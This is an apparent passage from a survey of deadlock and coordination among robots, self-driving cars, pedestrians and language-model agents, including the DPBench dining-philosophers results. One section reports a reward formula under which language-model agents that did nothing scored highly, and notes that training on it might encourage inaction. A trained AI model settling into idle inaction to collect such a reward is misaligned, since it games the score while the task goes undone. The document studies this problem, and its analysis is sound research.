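The paper also proves that the planner clears a stall in a finite number of steps, with every robot in the group reaching at least its next waypoint. The proof requires that the small grid puzzle has a solution and that each connected part of the grid has at least two empty cells. A corridor packed with robots would not meet the second condition. The proof also assumes that the learned policy will follow the new points. This is the weakest step, because the same policy has just stalled and still avoids its neighbours while following the points. The proof mentions a limit on the policy's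 top speed, but that does not stop it from standing still. The experiments suggest that the policy usually follows the points, but the theorem does not establish this.

### Self-play in driving

Copies of a policy can also learn to deal with one another by training together, which is called self-play. *TerraZero* (2026) describes this as appealing for driving because the surrounding traffic improves along with the policy, so the exercises get harder without anyone designing them.

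*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest demonstration, a policy trained on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving without any human examples. The simulator, GIGAFLOW, produced 42 years of driving experience per hour on one eight-GPU machine. The policy set new records on three driving benchmarks and did better than earlier systems in recorded traffic with human drivers. The paper also reports an average of 17.5 years of continuous simulated driving between incidents.

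*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) describes GIGAFLOW's long-distance test as self-play in which incidents are collisions and departures from the road. The test therefore measures how safely the policy drives among copies of itself, but not how often cars get stuck or how the policy drives among drivers that learned elsewhere.

Later projects have extended self-play. *SHRED* (2026) trains cars, cyclists and pedestrians together and gives each its own model of motion, whereas GIGAFLOW used one model for all of them. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) trains policies on images instead of lists of positions, and *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) uses self-play on a city's map to prepare a policy for that city. However, self-play did not consistently outperform simpler training in *DriveZero*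 (2026), which compared a policy trained alongside up to ten copies of itself with one trained as the only learning car among recorded and rule-driven traffic.

### Conventions that strangers do not share

Copies that train together can solve the doorway problem by learning a convention. If they learn that the robot on the left goes first, the left robot scores 10 points, the right robot scores 9.9, and neither waits longer than necessary. "Right goes first" would score just as well, so chance determines which convention emerges from a training run. Robots from different runs can therefore have conflicting conventions when they meet.

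| Convention of the robot on the left | Convention of the robot on the right | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Left goes first | Left goes first | The left robot goes, then the right |
| Right goes first | Right goes first | The right robot goes, then the left |
| Left goes first | Right goes first | Both go and crash |
| Right goes first | Left goes first | Both wait |

Both policies would have had perfect records in self-play, which never tests the last two rows.

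Sisask and colleagues trained their own policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, for eventual use there, and found that copies had learned a convention of this kind for who goes first, but it did not follow the rules of the road. They set up 63 encounters between two copies, one on a main road and one on a side road with a give-way line. The cars would have collided if both had held their speed. None collided, but in 59% of encounters the car on the main road gave way to the one on the side road. Hiding the line from the policy changed the outcome in only one encounter.

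A human driver on the side road would normally give way, so if the policy's car on the main road also gives way, both stop. If the human is on the main road and the policy's car is on the side road, both may go. A policy that observes the other car can often recover from such a clash, but it has not been trained with drivers who follow the opposite rule.

The policy did get blocked in 17% of the test scenarios in CARLA, a driving simulator whose other cars are controlled by a separate program. In one kind of blockage, the policy pulled out to pass a vehicle while another car was approaching. Both cars braked in time, but then neither did anything to clear the way. In another, the policy froze halfway round a tight turn although it had room to finish.

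Sisask and colleagues conclude that their policies rely too heavily on the cooperation of other vehicles. But GIGAFLOW's self-play policy had a blockage rate of zero on the same benchmarks, so self-play does not always lead to blockages. GIGAFLOW's policy was about ten times larger and, unlike theirs, had trained on CARLA's maps.

One remedy is to vary the partners in training. In both projects, each simulated car received its own random reward weights, so some cars put avoiding collisions above everything else and others gave this little weight. In the Tartu training, 49% of collisions involved a car from the least careful tenth, although only about 19% of random pairs would include one. This variety prepares a policy for careless drivers, but all the cars still run the same network and can share the same conventions.

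Human data can shift the conventions that policies learn towards those people use. *SPACeR* (2025) rewards the policy for behaving like a separate model of human driving. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, warn that pure self-play can produce "alien driving conventions incompatible with people". They add 30 minutes of human driving data, 2,500 times less than comparable imitation methods use, to push the policy mildly towards human behaviour. The resulting policies coordinated with human drivers in recordings they had not trained on. Because recorded drivers cannot respond, this shows that the policies fit in with normal human driving, but not that they can resolve a standoff with a person.

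### Language models at the dining table

Language models pose the problem in another form, because they have been trained on text about coordination but usually not trained together on the task. In DPBench, Hasan and BusiReddyGari gave several instances of one model the roles of the dining philosophers. An episode lasted up to 30 steps, and at each step a philosopher could take the left fork, take the right fork, release or wait. The standard instructions named the puzzle, warned about deadlock and set the goal of maximising meals while sharing them fairly.

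The philosophers all chose at once in the simultaneous version and took turns in the sequential version, where each saw the result of the previous move. An episode counted as deadlocked as soon as every fork was held and nobody had two, or if time ran out before everyone had eaten enough. The first condition is looser than the usual definition of deadlock, since a philosopher could still put a fork down. The table gives results for five philosophers who could not send messages, with 20 or 30 episodes per entry.

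| Model | Deadlock, simultaneous | Deadlock, sequential |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 13% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% |

Choosing at random led to fewer deadlocks than any model did, although the difference from GPT-5.2 could be due to chance. Lehmann and Rabin's result makes this less surprising. Instances of one model that receive the same instructions tend to reason alike and reach for the same side. The better a model is at settling on one sensible first move, the more likely all five instances are to make that move.

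Taking turns removes that symmetry, and four of the six agents then never deadlocked. Claude Opus 4.5 failed for a different reason. It chose to wait in about 36% of moves in its failed sequential episodes, compared with 11% for Gemini 2.5 Flash in the same setting. No philosopher ever held two forks or released one, so time ran out. This failure is more like the two robots at the doorway than a ring of philosophers who each hold a fork.

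Hasan and BusiReddyGari then changed the conditions of the simultaneous version one at a time, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model with the most deadlocks.

| Change | Deadlock | Meals per step, whole table |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.15 |
| One round of messages before each move | 87% | 0.14 |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% | 0.56 |
| Five rounds of messages | 5% | 0.53 |
| Memory of the last five steps | 90% | 0.27 |
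| Instruction to predict what neighbours will do | 5% | 0.59 |
| Instruction to wait a turn or two sometimes | 0% | 0.28 |
| Even-numbered philosophers start on the right, odd-numbered on the left | 0% | 0.73 |
| Ten philosophers instead of five | 10% | 1.11 |

One round of messages did not help because the philosophers all announced their plans at the same time. They then knew that their plans clashed but had no chance to agree on who would change. With three rounds, they could revise their plans before acting, and they did what they had announced 76% of the time. The extra rounds meant that an episode needed four to five times as many calls to the model.

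The left-right rule, which the study calls "resource ordering", takes only a paragraph of instructions and produced the most meals for a table of five. It also had the lowest fairness score of any condition, 0.41 on a scale where 1 is an equal split. The benchmark gives a contested fork to the philosopher with the lower number, so the same philosophers probably kept losing. When bare instructions did not mention a goal, no philosopher ate, so the fairness score was 1.

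Deadlock in DPBench becomes less likely with ten philosophers, because it requires every fork at the table to be taken. More cars on a road do not reduce the risk in the same way, because four cars in a ring are enough to deadlock, however many others are nearby.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that the protocol, rather than the model's capability, determines whether agents deadlock. Their experiments with Gemini 2.5 Flash show that the protocol can account for nearly all the difference in deadlock rates. But the model matters too, since the first comparison found rates from 25% to 90% across models under a single protocol, and they varied the protocol conditions mostly for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A result of 0% in 20 episodes is also compatible with a true rate of up to 16%.

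### A high score without a meal

Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026), in *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers*, tested newer models and asked whether a reward of the kind used in training would detect good coordination. They ran 630 episodes with 5, 10 or 15 philosophers. Each philosopher had five turns, in an order that changed every round, and each episode received a score:

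```
reward  =  1.0 × (1 if no deadlock, otherwise 0)

         + 0.5 × (meals eaten / total number of turns)

         − 0.3 × (variance of the philosophers' meal counts)

         − 0.1 × (share of moves spent doing nothing)
```

The results for five philosophers come from 30 episodes per model. The last column is the reported meal rate multiplied by the 25 turns in an episode.

| Model | Reward | Deadlock | Meals per episode |
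|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.866 | 10% | 2.6 |
| Grok 4.2 | 0.848 | 10% | 1.9 |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 0.827 | 17% | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.676 | 30% | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.454 | 53% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.128 | 87% | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on this reward | 0.092 | 90% | 0.2 |

Mistral-Small came third although none of its philosophers ever ate. It avoided deadlock in 83% of episodes, which earned it 0.833 points, and lost only 0.006 for idle moves. With 10 and 15 philosophers it had the highest reward, 0.99. The models never saw the reward formula, so Mistral-Small was not exploiting it. The formula gave most of its points for safety and did not distinguish a table that coordinated well from one where nothing happened.

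Under this formula, eating can even lower the score. The first meal at a table of five adds 0.02 points for throughput but subtracts 0.048 because the meal counts become unequal. Until a fourth philosopher eats, the score stays below that of a table where nobody has eaten. Few episodes reach a fourth philosopher's meal, because each meal takes at least three of a philosopher's five turns. For each of the four commercial models, the average penalty for unequal meals was larger than the average bonus for eating.

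In a smaller experiment with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the software could not read any of the model's answers as moves, so the philosophers did nothing and still scored a perfect 1.0 in all nine settings.

Training on this reward might encourage inaction. The trained Qwen3-14B did eat less than the original, but it also deadlocked slightly more often, and its reward did not differ significantly. Hasan and BusiReddyGari do not claim that the reward caused the change, because they did only one short training run. They suggest, but did not test, giving the no-deadlock bonus only when somebody has eaten.

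Neither study includes the stronger models released since mid-2026, so the percentages may not describe current systems. A toy task is more useful for isolating a cause, because every episode has the same rules, a known solution and an exact count of meals, so a change in the result is probably due to the condition that changed. But all the philosophers in an episode were copies of one model, while real agents may run different models, work for hours and not know in advance which resources they will need.

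### Locks and conflict detection for language-model agents

Teams of language-model agents now edit the same code, documents and computer clusters, and their developers are borrowing methods from databases to keep them from interfering with one another. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that many failures attributed to poor communication are classic database errors. For example, one agent may read a file and spend minutes working out a change while another agent rewrites the file. Databases have two standard defences against such errors. With locking, an agent reserves whatever it reads or changes until it has finished. With optimistic control, agents work without reserving anything, but an agent must start again if the information it used has gone out of date.

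*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested locking and optimistic control on ten pairs of office and cluster-repair tasks, chosen so that the two agents would conflict. Without any coordination, only 13% of trials ended correctly. Locking caused an average of 0.81 deadlocks per trial and was just 4% faster than running the agents one after the other. Typically, both agents read widely at the start, and then each needed to change something that the other had locked. Optimistic control caused 0.95 restarts per trial, ran 7% slower than taking turns and processed 83% more text. Forcing an agent to release its locks is the traditional cure for deadlock, but here the interrupted agent loses minutes of work and may already have changed a live system.

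Telling agents about each other's changes can create a livelock. Suppose one agent must set x to half of y and the other must set y to half of x. Each change makes the other agent's result out of date, so both keep halving forever.

CoAgent prevents this by ranking the agents before they start. Each agent is notified only of changes made by higher-priority agents, and it then repairs the affected part of its work. As with numbered forks, the fixed order keeps the dependencies from forming a loop. In the halving example, the first agent halves once, the second responds once, and both stop. Across the ten tasks, CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast as taking turns, and its results were correct nearly as often.

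The guarantee depends on the language model correctly judging whether a change affects its work, and it misjudged this in 5 of 100 trials. Irreversible actions, such as sending an email, must also wait until every higher-priority agent has finished, so they never happen if one of those agents never finishes.

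## Cautious vehicles among human drivers and pedestrians

CoAgent prevents standoffs by ranking its agents before they start work. A driverless car and a pedestrian often reach the same piece of road without an agreed ranking, and even where the law gives one of them priority, the other may ignore it. A pedestrian who learns that a certain kind of car always stops can also take advantage of this at the next street.

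### The game of chicken

Game theorists compare such meetings to chicken, a contest in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Suppose a pedestrian and a car are heading for the same spot on a road with no marked crossing, and whoever waits loses 5 seconds. We can also measure the harm of a collision in seconds, as the time a person would give up to avoid one, and set it at a million (about 12 days) for each side. The pedestrian's result comes first in each cell.

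| | Car stops | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian waits** | −5, −5 | −5, 0 |
| **Pedestrian crosses** | 0, −5 | −1,000,000, −1,000,000 |

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on by changing only its own. In one equilibrium, the pedestrian crosses and the car stops. In another, the car drives on and the pedestrian waits. In the third, both choose at random, and each goes with a probability of 1 in 200,000, so they nearly always wait for each other. The worse a collision would be, the more likely this is.

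If the car always stops, only the first column matters. Crossing costs the pedestrian nothing and waiting costs 5 seconds, so everyone who knows about the car crosses. On a street where somebody new steps out every 5 seconds, the car never moves again. In general, a pedestrian does better by crossing whenever

```
chance that the car keeps going   <   cost of waiting / cost of a collision
```

A car that kept going in 1 encounter out of 100,000 would therefore be enough to make these pedestrians wait.

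According to Millard-Ball (2016), in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary of a longer journal article, pedestrians on most streets give way to cars even when they have the right of way, because they have far more to lose from a collision and cannot rule out a drunk or inattentive driver. An autonomous car that is always sober, attentive and law-abiding removes this doubt. As long as the car has room to brake, pedestrians can cross "with impunity", and cyclists can ride in the middle of the lane. Autonomous cars could also cut in front of one another, because the other car will predictably brake.

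Millard-Ball expects this to slow autonomous cars in dense city centres. UC Santa Cruz, his university at the time, adds that this disadvantage may hold back their adoption.

The argument depends on pedestrians knowing which cars are autonomous. The Drive's account of the article points out that people who can't tell may wait until they are sure a car has seen them. The argument also depends on manufacturers having a reason to build cars that always stop. Maclean's gives liability as a reason, since Volvo and Google had said they would accept it for collisions involving their vehicles.

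### Chicken in small steps

A real encounter lasts several seconds, and both sides can change their minds. *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and Markkula, 2018) models it as a series of small games called Sequential Chicken. The model divides each path into boxes leading to the point where the paths cross. On every turn, the car and the pedestrian simultaneously choose to move one box (slow) or two (fast). Neither can stop, steer or signal. They collide if both are within one box of the crossing point at the same time.

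The solution works backwards from the crossing point. If the car is y boxes away and the pedestrian x boxes away, the position is worth whatever the two can expect from playing the best strategies in this table:

```
                 pedestrian slow       pedestrian fast

car slow         value(y−1, x−1)       value(y−1, x−2)

car fast         value(y−2, x−1)       value(y−2, x−2)
```

Suppose a car and a pedestrian are both three boxes away. If both go fast, they collide on this turn. If both go slow, they are two boxes away and will collide on the next turn whatever they do. They pass safely only if one goes fast and the other slow. When a collision is far worse than a delay, each does best by choosing fast or slow at random with nearly equal odds, so about half of these encounters end in a collision.

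Starting further back gives the two agents more chances to choose different speeds. If the penalty for delay is negligible, the probability of a collision is 1 in 3 from four boxes away, 1 in 8 from six and 1 in 55 from ten. From much further away, the remaining risk is so small that delay matters more, and both agents mostly go fast at first. Once one slows and the other doesn't, the faster one passes first.

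Fox and colleagues conclude that when position is the only signal, the best strategy for both the car and the pedestrian must include some chance of a collision. A car that always yields makes no progress, because pedestrians have no reason to let it through unless it occasionally refuses to yield. This conclusion depends on the model's rules, which don't allow cars to stop as real ones can. They also suggest that other forms of signalling could reduce the risk.

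### Objections to a credible threat

In 2018 the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission asked the public whether an automated vehicle should ever "edge through" pedestrians, so that someone who did not move faced some chance of injury. Of the 125 respondents who addressed the question, about 60 strongly opposed this and about 30 argued in favour, most of them with restrictions. Fox told the commissions that a vehicle cannot make any progress unless it is able to carry out a credible threat, although it would carry out the threat extremely rarely.

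A threat influences only people who notice it and can get out of the way. In the model, every pedestrian knows the risk and can respond. On a real street, the people hit on the rare occasions when the car did not stop would mostly be those who had not seen it, had misjudged it or could not move in time. DeafblindUK, a charity, told the commissions that edging through would be acceptable only if sensors could stop the vehicle before any contact, a condition that rules out the threat.

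A human driver who fails to stop has usually made a mistake, but a programmer who sets a probability of not stopping decides in advance that the car will sometimes hit people. Camara and Fox (2022), in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, acknowledge that the law might treat this as premeditation, and a resulting death as murder instead of manslaughter. They call the approach an "undesirable and unethical solution".

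The commissions' consultation summary describes the problem that an automated system may not be able to tell people strolling across the road from a group gathered around an injured person. A driver with the right of way might reasonably creep through the first group, but not the second.

Supporters replied that people already accept some risk when they step in front of traffic. The law firm Mills & Reeve and the developer FiveAI stressed that such encounters would happen at low speed. Apollo Vehicle Safety, a consultancy, distinguished between edging forward to encourage people to give way and deliberately allowing the car to touch someone. But once pedestrians know that the car will always stop before touching them, they have little reason to give way when it edges forward.

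Camara and Fox look for a penalty that is real but mild. People feel uncomfortable when something comes too close, and the most sensitive zone is usually estimated to extend 0.45 metres from the body. Suppose having a car's bumper that close feels as bad as losing 10 seconds. By the formula above, a car that came this close in more than half of its encounters would make a 5-second wait worthwhile for pedestrians, without hitting anybody. The car would have to be slow enough to stop reliably from that distance, and it would still be deliberately distressing people who had not consented. Camara and Fox compare this to a Facebook experiment that drew wide criticism in 2014 because the company had deliberately shown some users sad news without their consent.

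### Do people take advantage of cautious cars?

*Crashes not the fault of the driverless car, says Google*, a 2015 New York Times report carried by the Irish Times, describes a test in 2009, long before these models existed, in which a Google car could not get through a four-way stop. The car waited for the other drivers to stop completely and let it go, but they kept inching forward. They didn't need to know that the car was a robot to do this, because people also compete for position this way with one another. Google responded by making the car inch forward too and watch for signs that the others were letting it go.

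Fortune (2015) reported that human drivers had hit Google's cars from behind in 12 of 16 minor accidents, and suggested that overcautious driving by Google's cars was a possible cause. Google rejected this explanation, according to Insurance Journal's *Driverless Car Accidents Pile Up As They Obey Laws* (2015), although Dmitri Dolgov, the project's principal engineer, compared the cars to "a cautious student driver or a grandma". Whether caution contributed cannot be determined from these 16 accidents, because the sample is small and has no comparison group.

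Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen studied how self-driving cars and people misunderstand each other in *The Halting Problem* (2023). According to the University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023), they analysed 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos. In one, a family of four stands at the kerb of a residential street. As a self-driving car slows down, the adults wave it on, but it stops beside them for 11 seconds. When the family starts to cross, the car starts moving too, and the family jumps back onto the pavement.

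This family was trying to give way, so the encounter is the opposite of exploitation. First both sides waited and then both went, the two outcomes in the chicken table that nobody wants. Brown later reported in The Conversation that, in his team's recordings, the cars most often responded to an unusual situation by stopping. The videos show in detail how encounters go wrong, but not how often, because enthusiasts chose what to film and upload. In Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), Brown explains that people signal their intentions by driving faster or slower, and that computers still have difficulty with this kind of interaction.

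Some pedestrians do test the cars. The Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission noted in their consultation summary many examples of people stepping in front of automated vehicles during trials. In some cases, pedestrians who would not give way made it hard for a vehicle to leave a car park. The summary gives no rates, so it doesn't show whether this was common or increased as people got used to the vehicles.

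Experiments can measure how much delay people will accept to avoid a collision. Camara and Fox describe one in which pairs of volunteers walked towards each other in a laboratory and negotiated who would pass first. The best-fitting model treated a collision as equivalent to a delay of about 3 seconds, probably because bumping into another volunteer was harmless and the participants treated the task as a competition. In virtual reality, with a simulated car approaching, participants believed that the car might hurt them and did not risk a collision, and the equivalent delay was close to infinity.

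*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) reports the first test of Sequential Chicken with a real vehicle. Soni and Fox asked 27 people to make 20 crossings each in front of a small self-driving vehicle that played the game and treated a collision as being as bad as a 100-second delay. For safety, the vehicle's top speed was 0.2 metres per second, and participants had to put one foot on each floor tile, which slowed them to match. Because the software hid pedestrians from the vehicle's normal obstacle detection, a person on board held down a switch and could stop the vehicle by letting go.

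Out of 5,773 recorded moments, 572 involved a conflict over who would go first, and the pedestrian eventually won 57% of these. This percentage is weak evidence about exploitation, because the experimenter started the vehicle closer after the pedestrian won and further away after the pedestrian lost, which pushed the results towards an even split. The model fitted the pedestrians' choices best when it treated a collision as being as bad as a 3-second delay, as in the earlier walking experiment. Soni and Fox suggest that participants trusted the person on board to prevent a collision, and that the 3-second value may partly reflect discomfort at near misses.

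The clearest sign of exploitation came from three emergency stops. The participants said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing the person with the switch and would have been less aggressive without this safeguard. As Millard-Ball predicted, they pushed ahead because they knew something would stop the vehicle. But there were only three of these stops in 540 crossings, all in an artificial setting. The experiment also had no comparison group facing a vehicle that always yielded, so it doesn't show how much the threat helped the vehicle make progress.

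### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Another way to keep a car from being too timid is to limit how badly it must expect others to behave, as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) does. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) point out that no car can guarantee it will never be in a crash, since a car boxed in by traffic can't escape if a neighbour swerves into it. RSS instead aims to ensure that a car never causes a crash and can compensate for other people's reasonable mistakes. If everybody followed its rules, there would be no crashes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also wanted the rules to allow agile driving, because overly defensive cars confuse other drivers and block traffic.

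The best-known rule sets the minimum distance to the car in front. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) gives it as

```
d  =  v_r ρ  +  ½ a ρ²  +  (v_r + ρa)² / 2b_min  −  v_f² / 2b_max
```

Here v_r is the speed of the car behind and v_f that of the car in front. The rule assumes that the car in front suddenly brakes at up to b_max. The car behind has a reaction time ρ, during which it may accelerate at a rate of up to a. It then brakes at a rate of at least b_min.

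In this example, two cars travel at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 metres per second squared.

| Part of the calculation | Distance |
|---|---|
| Rear car covers while reacting | 7.5 + 0.25 = 7.75 m |
| Rear car covers while braking | 16² / 8 = 32 m |
| Front car covers while braking | 15² / 16 = 14.1 m |
| Minimum gap | 7.75 + 32 − 14.1 = 25.7 m |

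The required gap depends heavily on how hard the car in front is assumed to brake. If it could stop instantly, the gap would have to be 39.8 metres. If it never braked harder than 4 metres per second squared, 11.6 metres would be enough. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want carmakers and regulators to agree on these values, which would amount to a public decision about how cautious cars should be.

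RSS rules out some kinds of excessive caution, but as Cai and colleagues observed, it does not guarantee progress. Other drivers can exploit its safety margins. In the Irish Times report, Bill Windsor, an insurance safety expert, said that other drivers often tried to squeeze into the gap his car's adaptive cruise control kept from the vehicle ahead. In the example, each driver who did so would force the car to fall back about 30 metres to restore its distance, delaying it by 2 seconds.

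Joining a stream of traffic can be harder still. A car 4.5 metres long that must leave 25.7 metres both in front and behind needs a gap of 56 metres at this speed. If human drivers follow one another 1.5 seconds apart, the gaps are only 22.5 metres, so the car must wait until somebody makes room, and it starves in dense traffic where nobody does.

Two cars meeting head-on in a single lane raise the same issue. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a formal verification of RSS, proves that the RSS rules keep such cars from colliding when they share the duty to avoid a crash. Once both have stopped, they are safe, but a safety theorem does not determine which should reverse.

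RSS also leaves room for disagreement about what counts as a reasonable mistake. Ron Chrisley, a cognitive scientist at the University of Sussex, criticised a different planning method for assuming that other road users always obey the law. He told the Science Media Centre that it would be "cold comfort" for a bereaved family to hear that the car had not strictly caused the crash, if it could have avoided it by expecting predictable but illegal behaviour. A car that expects more bad behaviour prevents more of these crashes, but it must leave larger gaps and wait more often.

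### Waymo becomes more assertive

By 2015 Google was trying to make its self-driving cars less timid, and Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of that project, went further ten years later. Bindley (2025) reported in *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* that the company's cars in San Francisco had stopped deferring to everyone else. They changed lanes in a tunnel, pulled away quickly at green lights and went around obstacles that had once held them up.

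Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said that overly passive cars disrupt other traffic, and that Waymo could not have expanded in a city as busy as San Francisco without the change. Traffic rules can also conflict. A driver should not cross a double yellow line but should not obstruct traffic either, so Waymo's cars now cross the line to get around a stopped delivery truck, as a human driver would.

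Although one regular passenger had once been stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car, he or she now found the cars as capable as human Uber drivers. Other people described problems. A Waymo startled a pedestrian in a crosswalk by accelerating as soon as he had passed in front of it. Police in San Bruno stopped a car for an illegal U-turn, but at the time they had no power to cite a car without a driver. A resident repeated a friend's account of a Waymo rolling through a stop, though the company says its cars are designed to stop completely.

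Waymo reported that its cars had driven more than 100 million driverless miles in five cities and had 91% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers. These figures suggest that its cars are much safer than human drivers overall, but they do not show how the assertive style affected safety, because they do not separate it from the earlier, more timid driving. Bindley's article also gives no figures for delays before and after the change, so the only evidence that the change helped traffic is Waymo's explanation and a few people's impressions.

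### Who bears the cost

When a timid car waits unnecessarily, it delays its passengers and everyone behind it. Robotaxis that stall in service can delay traffic on whole streets. But people in front of a timid car can cross sooner and with less risk. Making the car more assertive reverses some of these effects, and who is worse off depends on the manoeuvre.

Going around a parked truck inconveniences almost nobody if the other lane is clear. Taking a turn early at a four-way stop, as Bindley saw one Waymo do alongside another car, saves the passengers a few seconds but delays other drivers. A car that accelerates close behind a pedestrian frightens them and leaves them a smaller margin for error. Camara and Fox propose mild penalties of this kind, whether or not Waymo intended one. The main inequality is that the pedestrian faces nearly all the physical danger, which a comparison of the time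 lost on each side would miss.

Competition could make this worse. In Sequential Chicken, a heavy vehicle goes first more often because it has less to lose from a collision. Camara and Fox note that people in a hurry therefore have a reason to buy large cars, until others do the same and the advantage disappears. They suggest taxes or other penalties to discourage this. Carmakers could start a similar race through software. Fox told the law commissions about informal conversations with a carmaker that had shown interest in programming its cars to match its assertive, masculine brand.

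Governments could instead put the burden on pedestrians. Several respondents to the consultation proposed making it an offence to obstruct an automated vehicle, with recordings from the car as evidence. Millard-Ball describes a similar option, in which cities remove crosswalks, put up fences and enforce jaywalking laws to keep traffic moving. Or cities could turn central streets over to pedestrians and have cars drop their passengers at the edge.

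A law against obstruction would affect far more people than those who step out to test a self-driving vehicle. A group of local officials who manage public footpaths told the commissions that most rural roads in Britain have no pavement, so people have to walk in the road. They warned that jaywalking rules could break up the footpath network.

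## Turn-taking and reservations at a single intersection

A driverless car and a pedestrian have to work out who goes first by watching each other. Cars with radios can settle the order before they arrive, either through a computer at the intersection or by sending messages to one another. If they all follow the same protocol, researchers can prove that every car gets through, but the proof depends on the rule for choosing who goes next. The simplest rule can leave a car on a side road waiting forever.

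### Booking a path across the intersection

*A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management* (Dresner and Stone, 2008) describes the best-known protocol, Autonomous Intersection Management (AIM). A program called the intersection manager takes reservations from approaching vehicles.

1. An approaching car sends a request with its expected arrival time and speed, its lane, the way it wants to turn, its size and how hard it can accelerate and brake.
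2. The manager divides the intersection into a grid of tiles and simulates the car's path across it, noting which tiles the car and its safety margin would occupy at each moment.
3. If another car has already reserved one of those tiles for the same moment, there is a conflict. The manager tries one path on which the car accelerates to top speed and one at constant speed, and refuses the request if neither works.
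4. If a path is free, the manager reserves its tiles and sends a confirmation that tells the car how to accelerate.
5. A car without a reservation slows down, asks again and stops at the line if it has to. It never enters without one.

A lost message can delay a car but cannot cause a collision, because no car acts on a reservation until it receives the confirmation.

Each reservation covers the whole path, so a car never stands on one tile waiting for the next. This all-or-nothing approach is one of the classical cures for deadlock, and it prevents four cars from forming a ring inside the intersection. The tiles also let many cars cross at once. A 2020 survey, *Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Intersection Management*, describes a coarser scheme that admits one car at a time, and another that reserves only the points where paths conflict.

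In Dresner and Stone's simulations, with three lanes in each direction and only automated cars, average delay reached 0.35 seconds in heavy traffic. They report that AIM can cut delays to about a hundredth of those at traffic lights.

Dresner and Stone's prototype did deadlock, because it made cars cross at their arrival speed. A car that has to travel 20 metres to clear the intersection takes 0.8 seconds at 25 metres per second but 20 seconds at 1 metre per second. A car that had slowed down therefore held its tiles for longer, which made the next car slow down even more. In heavy traffic, cars eventually booked such long crossings that the simulator ran out of memory. Dresner and Stone fixed this by letting cars accelerate inside the intersection and by refusing constant-speed crossings below 10 metres per second.

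Another fault was that a car sometimes reserved tiles that the car at the front of its lane needed, although it could not get past that car to use them. The manager now uses each car's arrival speed and the time until it arrives to estimate its distance from the intersection. After refusing one car, it also refuses cars further back in that lane until a car at the same distance or closer has a reservation.

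### How first come, first served starves a side road

The basic AIM policy is first come, first served, based on when a car makes its request rather than when it reaches the line. *A Market-Inspired Approach for Intersection Management in Urban Road Traffic Networks* (2014) explains that when two cars want the same tiles at the same time, the one that asked first gets them. This favours cars on a fast main road, which can ask several seconds before they arrive. A car stopped on the side road asks for tiles it needs immediately, and it takes longer to cross them because it starts from rest.

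Suppose a main-road car arrives every 3 seconds, occupies the contested tiles for 1 second and books them 5 seconds ahead. A side-road car reaches its stop line at time 0 and needs the same tiles for 3 seconds. In this timeline, each column is one second, the letters are main-road reservations and an x marks a conflict.

```
second            0  1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9  10
main road         .  A  .  .  B  .  .  C  .  .  D
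asks at 2 s             ?  ?  x                     refused: B
asks at 5 s                      ?  ?  x            refused: C
asks at 8 s                               ?  ?  x   refused: D
```

The side-road car requests a reservation at the best possible moments, just after a main-road car has cleared the tiles, but every request fails. It cannot cross as long as the stream of main-road cars continues. A philosopher in Dijkstra's dining philosophers problem starves in the same way when his two neighbours eat in overlapping turns.

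One of Dresner and Stone's stated aims was for every car to cross eventually, even if the others would be better off leaving it stranded. Au, Shahidi and Stone (2011) point out in *Enforcing Liveness in Autonomous Traffic Management* that first come, first served does not achieve this when one road is much busier than the other. Ordinary traffic lights do, though with far longer delays.

### Batches and locks

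Au and colleagues changed the manager so that it no longer answers most requests immediately. It holds them in a queue and, every half second in their experiments, takes out those with proposed arrival times in the next 3 seconds or so. It then considers this batch in order of cost, highest first:

```
cost  =  a × (waiting time)^b        with a = 1 and b = 2 in the experiments
```

A car that has waited 2 seconds at the line has a cost of 4, and one that has waited 10 seconds has a cost of 100. A main-road car that has not waited has a cost of 0, so the side-road car in the timeline would go ahead of B if their requests fell in the same batch.

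Even when the manager sorts each batch, a waiting car may never get a reservation, because cars from earlier batches could hold the tiles it needs every time. Au and colleagues added a lock to prevent this. Once a waiting car's cost passes a threshold, the manager grants no new reservations to cars whose paths cross that car's path until the waiting car has one. With their threshold of 700, the lock takes effect after 26.5 seconds.

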